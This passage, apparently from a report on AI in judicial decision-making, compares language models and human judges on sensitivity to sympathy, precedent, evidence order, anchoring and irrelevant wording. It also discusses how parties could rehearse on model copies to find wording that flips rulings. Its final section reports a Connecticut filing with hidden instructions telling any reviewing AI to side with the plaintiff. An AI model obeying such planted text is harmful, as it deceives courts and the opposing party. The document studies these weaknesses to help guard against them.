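| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges' column uses corrected data because three judges wrote reasons for affirming but then recorded a reversal. The correction narrows the gap between the two defendants to about 37 points.

The contrast is sharpest in the first row, where the precedent favoured convicting a likeable man. GPT-4o affirmed every time, while most of the judges reversed. Legal scholars use "formalism" for deciding by rules and precedent alone, and "legal realism" for the view that judges also respond to morality, policy and sympathy. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o, like the students, is a formalist.

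That is true of GPT-4o's response to sympathy, but precedent affected its rulings less than the label suggests. Changing the precedent moved GPT-4o's affirmance rate by 22 percentage points and the students' by about 31. When the precedent favoured reversal, GPT-4o still affirmed three times out of four. Posner and Saran suspect that it leans towards affirming in general, since most real appeals end that way.

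The evidence about the judges is also limited. The 31 judges were split into four groups of about eight, and nearly all of the sympathy effect comes from the two groups whose precedent favoured affirming. In the other two groups, the affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by only 5 percentage points. The judges also affirmed the likeable man's conviction twice as often when the precedent favoured him, which neither formalism nor sympathy explains.

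### What happened when GPT-4o had to consider sympathy

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o rule more like the judges. They added an instruction to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, because real judges often do, and repeated it at the end of the prompt. The defendant's character still made no significant difference, but the precedent stopped making a difference.

The defendant's likeability had not changed GPT-4o's rulings, but the instruction to consider sympathy made it affirm more often. It had already affirmed 98% of the time when the precedent favoured affirming, so almost all of the increase must have come from cases in which the precedent favoured the defendant. The instruction therefore hurt defendants with the law on their side, whether or not they were likeable.

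An operator who adds such an instruction wants some rulings to change, so a shift in favour of Horvat would have meant the model was following the instruction. The instruction did not tell the model to give precedent less weight. Posner and Saran concede that small changes of wording can have large effects, and that they can't be sure whether the content of their instructions or chance produced the results. Two other versions of the instruction, one mentioning remorse, gave similar results, so a quirk of one phrase is unlikely to explain them.

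The model's written reasons did not reveal the change. They often mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but called it irrelevant to his guilt. They still cited precedent 89% of the time, although the choice of precedent no longer had a detectable effect on the outcome.

Other instructions had different effects:

- **Predicting a panel.** Asked how many of 25 judges would affirm, GPT-4o answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth.
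- **Adopting a philosophy.** GPT-4o read a classic article in which five fictional judges disagree about a murder case, and predicted that two of them would reverse Horvat's conviction. When told to apply each judge's philosophy itself, it affirmed every time. As a legal realist, it gave social and practical reasons for reaching the result that the precedent already supported.
- **Acting as a scholar.** Asked as a legal scholar whether the trial court's decision was correct, GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than it had as a judge. It also responded to the defendant's character for the first time.

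Posner and Saran say the scholar instruction made GPT-4o act more like a human judge. But they also report that the instructed model agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, whom the judges had favored. The scholar role changed how the model used an irrelevant fact, as roles changed models' advice about breaking contracts.

### Other models on the same appeal

The trial judgment was about 164,000 words long, too long for GPT-4o, so the model first summarised it and the precedents. Posner and Saran later tested models that could read these documents in full. They ran six other models at two temperatures each, and GPT-4o at two more temperatures. Twelve of these 14 tests produced rulings closer to the students' than to the judges'.

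None of the tests on summarised documents found a sympathy effect. Of the eight tests on full documents, three found that the model favoured the sympathetic defendant, one found that it favoured the unsympathetic one, and four found no effect. The three results favouring the sympathetic defendant came from Llama 4 Scout and from GPT-4.1 at the higher temperature. Gemini 3 Pro, the most advanced model tested, followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character at both temperatures.

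Posner and Saran's description of the materials contradicts their suggestion that summarising had removed the subtle cues about the defendant's character. The cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, and GPT-4o received both word for word. It also mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work in its opinions. No model read the case in both forms, so the difference could come from the length of the file or the choice of models.

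Some of the effects may also be noise. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4.1 affirmed more often when the precedent favoured reversal, but at 1.0 it followed the precedent. A higher temperature makes the model's output more random, and it is hard to see why that would reverse the direction of the effect.

### A car accident with a rule and a standard

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges a more ordinary problem than a war-crimes appeal. A driver had injured his passenger, a friend, and a court had put her pain, disfigurement and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

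In every version, the accident happened in one of the two states and both people lived in the other. If the court sat in Wyoming, a firm rule required the judge to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. If it sat in South Dakota, a looser standard called for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both people lived. They also varied which person was more sympathetic, so a party might be a paramedic in one version and a drug dealer in another.

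In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same documents, this time in full, and ran each of the eight versions 25 times. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy made no significant difference to either. The judges applied the Kansas cap in 33% of cases with a sympathetic defendant and 29% of cases with a sympathetic plaintiff, so the large effect in the war-crimes appeal did not appear in this dispute.

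The judges' overall accuracy of 52% understates how well they did. Under Wyoming's firm rule, 10 of 13 judges were correct. Under South Dakota's standard, 22 of 48 were, and most of the errors came from versions in which the standard favored Kansas law, which caps damages. Posner and Saran think that some judges disliked denying a badly injured woman full compensation, and that the loose standard let them avoid doing so. They also doubt that the standard has only one right answer, since it requires judges to weigh several connections. If it permits either result, many of the judges' "errors" were lawful decisions, and GPT-5's perfect score under the standard shows consistency more than accuracy.

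Seven other models decided the same case. None responded to sympathy, but they differed widely in how well they followed the law:

| Decision-maker | Legally correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-4.1 applied the law of the state where both people lived every time, whichever court it was supposed to act as. Sympathy did not affect its rulings, but it also failed to apply the rule that should have decided half of the cases.

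GPT-4o's mistakes resembled the judges'. All 21 came from versions in which the South Dakota standard pointed to Kansas law. In 12 of those mistakes, the model treated the driver's move to another state after the accident as relevant, as did 9 of the 17 judges who went wrong in those versions. Seven of GPT-4o's mistaken opinions, but none of the judges', mentioned that Nebraska had no cap.

### One model run many times

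Jonathan Choi objected that 200 runs of GPT-5 are not comparable to 200 judges. Posner and Saran accept this and compare repeated runs to asking the same person again. The runs measure how one system responds to eight versions of one dispute, so they can't show how often it would follow the law in other disputes. Even for a single version, 25 identical rulings are compatible with a true deviation rate as high as 11%.

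The war-crimes experiment better shows how much single rulings can vary. Posner and Saran gave each run a seed, a number meant to fix the model's random choices, and later repeated all 100 runs with the same seeds. The effects of sympathy and precedent stayed about the same, but 24 of the 100 rulings changed. Judging by the rates in the first table, about 20 would have changed if the seeds had no effect. So even if GPT-4o ignores sympathy on average, a defendant's conviction could still depend on which run the court used.

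The same problem affects claims that models are less "noisy" than judges. Gazal (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced defendants in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less, and they were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. Replacing many judges with one model would remove the disagreement between judges. But a system that ignored the facts and always imposed the average sentence would be closest of all, so closeness to the average is weak evidence that a model responds properly to the facts.

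### Law or justice, as instructed

The instruction mattered far more than sympathy in a larger set of experiments. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions on short cases in which a legal rule conflicted with a just outcome.

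People balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by what was just. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents had little effect. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

Changing "law" to "justice" in an instruction is a material change, so a model that switches sides in response is following its instruction. The problem arises when an instruction leaves the balance between the two open. Many legal standards ask for a fair result within the rules, and a model that treats this as a choice between law and justice might apply whichever one the phrasing happens to suggest. Katz and Zamir's experiments make that plausible, though they compared clear instructions rather than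 open ones.

*Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) found a similar problem in moral dilemmas. GPT-4 judged acts by their consequences and essentially ignored an instruction to judge by duties instead. OpenAI's o3-mini, a later reasoning model, followed that instruction but did not balance duties against consequences when told to.

The rigidity also appears outside court, in an experiment on contracts that Katz describes in *AI and the Law*. People sometimes waived their rights or shared a loss when the other party was in real hardship, but GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally correct.

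### When the evidence comes in a different order

Bessis and colleagues report the main contrary result. They varied how the evidence in criminal cases was presented but kept the people in it the same. They used six simplified Polish cases that judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople had already rated. Each file had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and the reader rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. Some readers gave a rating only at the end, while others also gave one after the first part.

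Both people and models gave higher final ratings when the incriminating part came last. The average increase, in points on the scale, was:

| Who rated | One rating at the end | Extra rating halfway |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o was at least as sensitive to the order as people were. Average ratings from 720 runs per model hardly changed when the researchers lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.2, so chance variation doesn't explain the results.

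In people, the halfway question strengthened the influence of whichever part came last. It lowered the final rating by about 0.5 points when that part was exonerating and raised it by 0.4 when it was incriminating. In GPT-4o, it raised the final rating by 0.7 points in one order and 1.3 in the other. An insurer or court that added a preliminary assessment to its procedure could therefore have made GPT-4o harsher on defendants whichever part came last. GPT-5.2's rating rose by about 0.3 when the incriminating part came last and otherwise stayed the same.

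Bessis and colleagues also found that telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the effect of order by about 0.3 points, from an average of about 1.5. Telling it to act as an impartial legal expert made no reliable difference. The models had to answer with only a number, so this did not test written reasoning.

The study measured ratings of guilt, not how often verdicts flipped, so it can't show how many convictions would have depended on the order.

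### Victims, prestige and public opinion

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models from 2025 for two human tendencies: seeing victims as more moral than other people, and letting one impressive trait influence other judgements. The models read about a student called Lucia who lent a classmate her iPad. They rated Lucia's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the classmate broke the iPad than when the classmate returned it undamaged. The increase was 0.5 points in the human study used as a benchmark.

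Prestige had mixed effects. In a discrimination case, the models awarded 1.6 to 3.1 times as much against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one, compared with 3 times as much in the human benchmark. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor who stole from patients about a year more in prison than a receptionist who did the same, but the other models that answered gave the two similar sentences. Changing an expert witness's university from Ohio State to Yale moved the models' ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence by at most 0.6 points out of 10, compared with 1.5 points for people.

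Not all of these differences are errors. A doctor who steals from patients may have abused a greater trust, and a court may set punitive damages partly by what a company can afford. The iPad comparison is less open to this objection, but it didn't involve deciding a legal question. Because Liu changed the original stories to keep the models from recognising them, the models and people did not judge identical material. Each average comes from ten runs, which in one case ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

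Pressure from outside the case may have a stronger effect. In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues (2026) added social-media sentiment to labour disputes and compared the models' awards with 10,000 real Chinese judgments. The models' awards differed from the courts' even without the posts. Adding the posts widened the gap substantially and made the awards unstable and often too high, especially for low-skilled jobs and emotionally charged topics. The real judges did not rule on the same disputes with and without the posts, so the comparison can't show whether public opinion would have swayed the judges less than the models.

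### Why the results differ

The size of the margin explains part of the disagreement. In the war-crimes appeal, GPT-4o affirmed 80% of the time for one defendant and 72% for the other when the precedent favoured reversal. That gap could easily be chance. If it were real, it would be a shift of about 0.44 in log-odds, and the same shift would lower a 98% affirmance rate only to 97%, a change that 25 runs could not detect. GPT-5's 200 correct rulings therefore don't rule out a pull from sympathy, but they show that any pull was too small to overcome the margin in that dispute.

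Posner and Saran's other results fit this explanation. The sympathy effects in newer models came mostly from versions of the appeal in which the precedent favoured reversal and so conflicted with the models' apparent lean towards affirming. People, too, seem most open to sympathy when the law is ambiguous. But a small margin isn't enough by itself. GPT-4o was wrong in about two-fifths of its rulings when the South Dakota standard pointed to Kansas, yet Posner and Saran found no sympathy effect across all its rulings on the accident.

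The files also differed in how much law they contained. Posner and Saran's models received statutes, precedents and legal argument from both sides. Bessis and colleagues asked for a probability of guilt, and Liu asked for moral ratings, prison terms and sums of money, mostly with no rule to settle the answer. A model with no rule to apply may rely more on whatever else is in the text. This is a conjecture, because none of these researchers ran the same case with and without the relevant law.

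A third difference is between traits and presentation. A defendant's remorse is stated in the file, and a model trained on legal writing can recognise it as irrelevant, as GPT-4o did when it wrote that Horvat's later conduct did not reduce his guilt. The order of the evidence isn't a statement the model can reject, and neither is a defendant's dialect, which swayed the verdicts in Hofmann and colleagues' tests. A proper test would try both kinds of change on the same case, for example by keeping Posner and Saran's accident file and reversing the order of the two parties' memoranda.

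## How does this differ from the weaknesses of human judges?

Human judges also respond to wording that should not matter. The clearer difference is that this weakness is easier to exploit in an AI system. Anyone with access to a model can put the same case to it again, practise on a copy of it, and reuse a successful phrase in every case it decides.

### Parole rulings before and after meals

The best-known evidence about judges comes from two Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, studied 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day and stopped twice to eat. The judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of the day. That rate fell almost to zero by the end of each session and returned to about 65% after each meal. The decline remained when the researchers allowed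 for the prisoners' offences, criminal records and time served. They suggested that tired judges fall back on the easiest ruling, which is to leave the prisoner where he is.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session and were less likely to win anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted after they took lawyers into account. But Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline was still as large.

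Glöckner's own objection is that scheduling could produce the fall in favourable rulings before lunch. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. If a judge had five minutes left before lunch and started only cases she expected to finish, Glöckner calculates that 46% of the unfavourable cases would fit, but only 12% of the favourable ones. The last cases before lunch would then be mostly refusals, even if she decided every case correctly. When Glöckner simulated such a judge, the rate of favourable rulings fell about as steeply as in the real data.

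This explanation requires the judge to have some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about the next case in advance. When Glöckner removed that foresight from his simulation, the decline disappeared. It came back when he made successive rulings resemble each other slightly and, like Danziger and colleagues in their graph, left out the last 5% of cases.

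Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, collected 804 new rulings from the same setting. The parole rate again fell during a session, but only from about 60% to about 30%. The decline did not depend on whether prisoners had lawyers, and there was little sign that judges aimed for a particular session length. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, so this is not an independent check, but it makes some effect of order likely on those boards, probably about half as large as the famous figure. Nobody has shown that hunger is the cause. Meier and colleagues also mention a study of asylum judges in which earlier applicants did worse.

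### Hot days and asylum rulings

The evidence that weather affects judges' rulings is much weaker. Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, studied about 207,000 US asylum cases from 2000 to 2004. They reported that when it was 10°F warmer outside, judges granted asylum 1.1 percentage points less often, a relative fall of 6.55%, even though they sat in climate-controlled buildings.

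Holger Spamann, who also worked on the war-crimes experiment, checked the data and reported in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"* (Spamann, 2022) that they paired the court in Arlington, Virginia, with the weather in Arlington, Texas, and included applications that people had withdrawn or abandoned. Correcting these and other errors reduced the effect to 0.4 points, with a margin of error that easily included zero. When he extended the period to 1990–2019, he found that judges granted asylum slightly *more* often on warm days.

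Heyes and Saberian maintained in their *Correction to Temperature and Decisions* (2022) that the main result had survived, but it did so only because they now left out Chinese applicants, who made up a quarter of the cases. They argued that a special law had given judges little discretion over most of these applicants. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, reviewed the dispute as an outsider and sided with Spamann. He found that judges differed as much over Chinese applicants as over everyone else, which suggests that they had just as much discretion. Later studies of criminal courts that Roodman lists found harsher outcomes on hot days in Texas and India, but essentially no effect in New South Wales. Temperature probably has a tiny effect or none on US asylum rulings.

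### Numbers that should not count

The evidence is strongest for anchoring, the tendency of a person's estimate to move towards a number they have just considered. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested it with numbers that were openly random. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes one of these experiments, in which judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation, and the instructions stated that this number was random. The participants still gave longer sentences after the higher demand.

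In the other experiment, the participants set the prosecutor's demand by rolling dice that the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. 79% said the roll was not relevant to their decision, but higher rolls led to longer sentences. The participants were junior lawyers, although later accounts often describe them as judges.

Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe a related experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months. The difference in sentences was more than a third of the 22-month difference between the demands.

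Bystranowski, Janik and Próchnicki pooled the legal experiments on anchoring. According to Palo Alto University's summary, the average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group. At that size, the average person who saw an anchor would give an answer further in its direction than about 72% of the people who didn't. The true effect may be smaller, because researchers seem to have published successful experiments more readily than failures. In a larger analysis covering many fields, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, numbers that people happened to see but didn't consider had a smaller effect or none, so a docket number on the cover of a file probably does little.

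### Judges respond to words too

A prosecutor's demand is text in the case file that can change while the offence and the offender stay the same. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes an experiment that the same three researchers published in 2001, with Guthrie as first author. US federal magistrate judges read about a plaintiff badly hurt in a collision with a delivery truck and set the damages. Half of them first had to rule on a frivolous request to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all of them refused, but those who ruled on it then awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the other judges' average of $1,249,000.

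In another of their experiments, administrative law judges set damages for a woman whose supervisor had racially abused and then fired her. She told some of them that she had seen a similar plaintiff win money on a "court TV show". When she also mentioned the amount, $415,300, the median award rose from $6,250 to $50,000.

Rachlinski and colleagues concede that many anchors could seem informative. For example, a judge might take the request to dismiss as a sign that the defendant thought the injury minor. That explanation doesn't fit another of their results, in which judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years. Only the form of the question changed, since 24 months and two years are the same punishment. This is very similar to the changes of form that flip models' rulings.

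The contrast between wording and personal traits also fails for a model that only reads, because it receives every trait as words. In Dai and Lin's criminal cases, a sentence in the file described the defendant's large, bright eyes. The officer's remorse in the war-crimes appeal was also described in writing. The federal judges decided that appeal on paper too, so they and the models received the officer's character in the same form.

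In a courtroom, a judge also sees faces, hears voices and gets tired. A model doesn't get tired, but its ruling can depend on how busy its server is, because the load can change the rounding errors in its calculations. Tiredness may push judges towards refusal, whereas there is no obvious reason for rounding errors to favour one side.

### Asking again with one phrase changed

The argument over whether lunch breaks affect parole rulings has lasted more than a decade, partly because nobody can bring the same prisoner before the same judge at a different hour. Posner and Saran write that the facts of every real case differ, so researchers can't rule out other explanations for a difference between rulings, and that real judges are rarely willing to take part in experiments.

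Experiments on judges usually give each version of a case to different judges, because a judge who saw both would remember the first. Such an experiment can show that the $75,000 request lowered the average award, but not which judges would have awarded more without it.

If the system keeps no memory of earlier sessions, a model can judge the same case repeatedly, starting afresh each time. Suppose a claimant loses and suspects that one phrase in the file was responsible. The operator could submit the original file 20 times, then 20 more times with only that phrase changed. If the claimant won 3 of the first 20 runs and 17 of the second, run-to-run variation would be very unlikely to explain the difference. This would test the phrase's effect in the claimant's own case, which no experiment on a group of judges can do.

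Because an AI system's faults can be reproduced, they are easier to find and correct than a judge's. The operator can run the same test again to check whether a repair has worked. The experienced judges in Englich's research were influenced by the prosecutor's demand as much as the junior lawyers were, and felt much more certain of their sentences.

Being able to replay a case with different wording is an advantage over human judges only if someone has the same version of the model, the same instruction and the complete file. A company may have withdrawn the model by the time a claimant complains. If the operator refuses access, the claimant is no better off than he would be with a judge. Someone must also suspect the phrase that changed the ruling, and a replay that produces a different ruling doesn't show which of the two is correct.

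### One phrase in 10,000 cases

Two systems with the same flip rate can carry very different risks. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 insurance claims, some phrases have no legal meaning but can help the claimant. In the first system, 100 judges decide 100 claims each, and each judge responds to a different phrase. Each judge's phrase appears by chance in 10 of her claims and flips the ruling in 2 of them, for a total of 200 flips, or 2% of all claims.

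In the second system, one model decides all the claims and responds to one phrase. The phrase appears by chance in 1,000 claims and reverses the ruling in 200 of them, which is also 2% of all the claims.

If one phrase becomes known and every claimant copies it, only the judge who responds to that phrase is affected. It changes her ruling on 20 of her 100 claims instead of 2. With the model, the phrase changes the ruling on 2,000 of all 10,000 claims, if the claims that newly contain it are as closely balanced as those that already did.

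| | 100 judges, each with a different phrase | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Flips while phrases appear by chance | 200 (2%) | 200 (2%) |
| Flips after every claimant copies one phrase | 218 (2.2%) | 2,000 (20%) |

A flip rate measured on ordinary files can therefore be a poor guide to the rate once people learn which wording changes rulings. The extra flips would all go the same way, so they would not cancel out in the insurer's accounts.

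The example exaggerates how much judges differ. If claimants knew which judge they would get and that judge's phrase, they could flip 2,000 claims in the first system too, though someone would have to discover 100 phrases instead of one. Judges also share some weaknesses. All eight parole judges ruled for prisoners more often at the start of a session than at the end, and researchers have found anchoring among judges in several countries. Any plaintiff can already copy the tactic of demanding high damages. Rachlinski and colleagues describe an experiment in which ordinary adults awarded more as the plaintiff's request rose from $20,000 to $5 million and then to $1 billion.

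Judges differ a great deal in other respects. Spamann notes that even after adjusting for the details of the cases, the gap in asylum grant rates between a fairly lenient judge and a fairly strict one (the 75th and 25th percentiles) is over 20 percentage points. This variety limits how many judges any one trick will work on, but it is also unfair, because an applicant's chances depend heavily on who hears the case. If a single model decided every case, applicants would no longer face that unfairness, but they would all be exposed to the same quirk.

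An operator could use several models and assign cases to them at random. This would help to the extent that the models have different weaknesses, but models from different companies were inconsistent on some of the same split appeals, and graders from the same company tended to share weaknesses. Random assignment would also make rulings depend partly on which model gets the case, as they can with human judges.

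### Practising on a copy

Lawyers have long rehearsed their arguments before colleagues who play the judge, and in large cases they hire mock jurors. But a colleague is only a rough substitute for the judge who will decide the case, and a lawyer can ask the same colleague to listen only so many times.

If an insurer or a court uses a publicly available model, a party can draft its statement in hundreds of ways, see how the same model rules on each, and submit the version that does best. The party doesn't need to know why that version works. The deliberate edits to Judge Newsom's questions show that such a search can succeed.

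The copy a party rehearses on is rarely perfect. The party may not know the operator's instruction or the other side's arguments, and either could change which wording works best. Keeping the instruction secret would make rehearsal less reliable, but it would also make it harder for an honest claimant to check for faults, because both depend on the same access.

Both sides can rehearse. Between two large companies, this might leave neither with much of an advantage. But it doesn't help a claimant who writes one honest account of a burst pipe and sends it to an insurer that has tested its reply 500 times. Wealthier parties can already hire better advocates in human courts. Rehearsal could widen that gap by rewarding parties for finding the AI's quirks as well as for making better arguments, or it could narrow the gap, since running a model costs far less than hiring a lawyer.

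### Guessing what will work

People often have a rough idea of what might sway a judge. They expect a remorseful defendant to do better than a defiant one, and a plaintiff who asks for more to get more. Legal rules reflect this knowledge. For instance, US courts bar the use of what the parties said in settlement talks.

However, people's intuitions about judges are far from complete. Danziger and colleagues asked 23 defence lawyers what influenced parole rulings, and none mentioned the order of the cases. They then showed three possible patterns to 16 members of the parole boards, including judges. Fifteen thought order made no difference, one thought a prisoner's chances improved during a session, and nobody chose the pattern found in the data. Knowing about a weakness doesn't remove it. In another experiment by Rachlinski and colleagues, judges who learned of a $10 million settlement demand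 awarded more, even though the file included a reminder that they were not allowed to use it.

Still, people can usually make sense of these effects once they hear about them. Few would have guessed that changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" could alter a ruling on insurance cover, or that one empty sentence could change which step o3 identified as the source of an error. In a dispute, the other side has to notice a trick before it can object. A lawyer will spot an irrelevant plea for sympathy, but she has no reason to object to a phrase that looks like filler. A court can't easily write a rule against such phrases, because the next one that works may look nothing like the last.

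The reply is that an operator can test a machine instead of guessing how it will behave, trying thousands of small changes in wording and finding effects that no lawyer would have predicted. This is a good answer for the changes the operator tries, but a weaker one against a party who tries different changes, is focused on one case, and has a strong reason to keep searching.

### What an appeal can correct

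Appeals are a safeguard for rulings by both human judges and AI systems, and they work best when the mistake is visible in the stated reasons. A judge who adds months to a sentence because of a random number doesn't write that down, and probably doesn't know it. A model's stated reasons can likewise omit what changed its ruling, so an appeal body that reads only the reasons might uphold either decision.

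Appeals from a human judge's ruling go to other people, who may not share the first judge's quirks. If an appeal from a model's ruling went back to the same model with the same file, the phrase that swayed the first decision would probably sway the second, so a person or a sufficiently different system would need to decide the appeal.

The machine has one advantage at this stage, which is that its operator can rerun cases without the irrelevant wording. If an appeal uncovered the phrase in the insurance example, the operator could search all 10,000 files for it and run the affected claims again. Nobody can rerun the original decisions on the prisoners whose cases came up just before lunch.

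## Has wording aimed at machines appeared in real proceedings?

Litigants in the United States and Brazil have hidden text in court filings to sway any AI system that processed them. None of these attempts is known to have changed a ruling. The effect such text could have depends on what a court uses AI for, which ranges from finding precedents to drafting the decision.

### Where AI takes part in rulings

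Researchers at Northwestern University surveyed 112 US federal judges in 2026 and found that 60% had used AI in their judicial work. According to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, only 17% used it weekly and 5% daily. Of those who used it, 30% used it most often for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Fewer than 5%, or at most five judges, used it to inform or make decisions. The judges reported their own use, and an AI tool's answer about case law can also shape a ruling when it is used only for research.

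Judge Newsom took advice of this kind from AI in the trampoline case. Feiner recounts in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. ChatGPT said yes, and Google's Bard listed the criteria under which it would. Newsom described this in a separate opinion and proposed that judges treat such answers as one source among several. The answers did not affect the result, because Snell's insurance application decided the case.

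Later in 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom asked several models the same question about the phrase "physically restrained", several times each. He said he was "spooked" when the answers differed subtly, but concluded that the variation resembled the variation in ordinary speech. Repeating the same question couldn't show whether a different wording would have changed the answers.

Other judges have followed Newsom. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman's *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* mentions a 2025 appeal in the District of Columbia. A dissenting judge included ChatGPT's output and cited Newsom, while a colleague raised concerns about reliability and bias.

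The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator comes much closer to deciding cases. As Feiner describes it, the system handles construction disputes that depend only on documents, and both parties must agree to use it. It summarises their submissions, lists the claims and builds a timeline, and the parties can correct its account. A human arbitrator then checks the key issues. The system analyses each issue and drafts an award with reasons, which the arbitrator can edit before signing. The association projects that a case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75.

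Judges on Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), one of the country's highest courts, can use an AI system called Logos to produce case reports and draft decisions, according to Bonin's *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial* (2026). Correio Braziliense's *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (2026) reports that the National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, requires a human to review AI output and forbids decisions by automated systems alone.

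### How much does a human signature protect?

In all of these arrangements a person formally makes the ruling. That protects the parties well against a plainly wrong draft, but less against a flip in a close case, because a competent arbitrator could sign either draft.

Whether the judge decides before seeing the AI's draft also matters. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, told Feiner that an undecided judge who asks for a draft opinion comes too close to "letting the AI get to the answer first". The judge may then play down the evidence against that answer. The arbitration association replies, in effect, that its arbitrators are about as likely to disagree with the system as with another human arbitrator. Even if that is right, it covers agreement on only one version of the file. Given a paraphrase, the system might have drafted the opposite award, and the arbitrator might have agreed with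 that too.

Nielsen and colleagues cite a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided the outcome first and then prompted a language model to justify it. Wording can't flip a ruling that the judge has already made. But a model that argues for whatever result it is given removes a check, since judges sometimes discover that a decision is wrong when they try to write down their reasons.

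### Asking until the answer fits

A judge who dislikes a model's answer can rephrase the question and try again. Suppose each new wording has a 20% chance of producing the answer she wants. If the wordings were independent, ten attempts would give her an 89% chance of getting it at least once. Real rewordings resemble each other, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 20%.

A judge could do this in good faith by stopping at the first answer that sounds sensible, which will often be the one that matches her own view. Newsom wrote that ChatGPT's definition fit his existing impressions. There is no evidence that he tried other wordings without reporting them, and he argued that judges should publish both their queries and the answers. He also listed manipulation by lawyers, judges and would-be litigants among the risks of his proposal.

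Still, an appendix contains only what the judge copies into it, so a reader can't tell whether the published query was the first attempt or the tenth. When Nielsen and colleagues tried to repeat Newsom's work on the trampoline case about a year later, they struggled to establish exactly what he had done, and the appendix gave little indication of when. Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the court published its decision. When the researchers put his questions to Gemini, the direction of the answer changed, not just its phrasing.

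They also suspect that judges will turn to AI mostly in hard cases, as Newsom did after puzzling over "landscaping" for hours. If so, judges will use it in the closest cases, where the choice of wording matters most.

An unpublished query is even harder to question. Nielsen and colleagues believe that there may be substantial undisclosed use by both lawyers and judges. Brazil's rules let judges choose whether to mention that AI helped draft a ruling, according to a manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges described in Queiroz (2026), *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*. The court's internal systems must log the use automatically, but a losing party may never learn that there was a prompt.

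### Hidden commands in a Connecticut case

Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports that a late July 2026 filing in a Connecticut court case contained hidden instructions telling any AI model that reviewed it to agree with the plaintiff. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The plaintiff, who was representing himself, had sued a medical company for privacy violations and discrimination, among other claims.

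Someone working for the court found the instructions after noticing that two of the plaintiff's documents had more blank space than his others and looking closer. The instructions could not have affected the court's reading, because Judge Walter Spader Jr. stated that the court does not use AI to process documents in any way.

Spader responded with a 14-page sanctions decision. He objected to the hidden text because the other side can answer only what it can see, and he compared it to an automated agent communicating covertly with a juror during a trial. He did not object to litigants using AI honestly, and wrote that it could help people who can't afford a lawyer.

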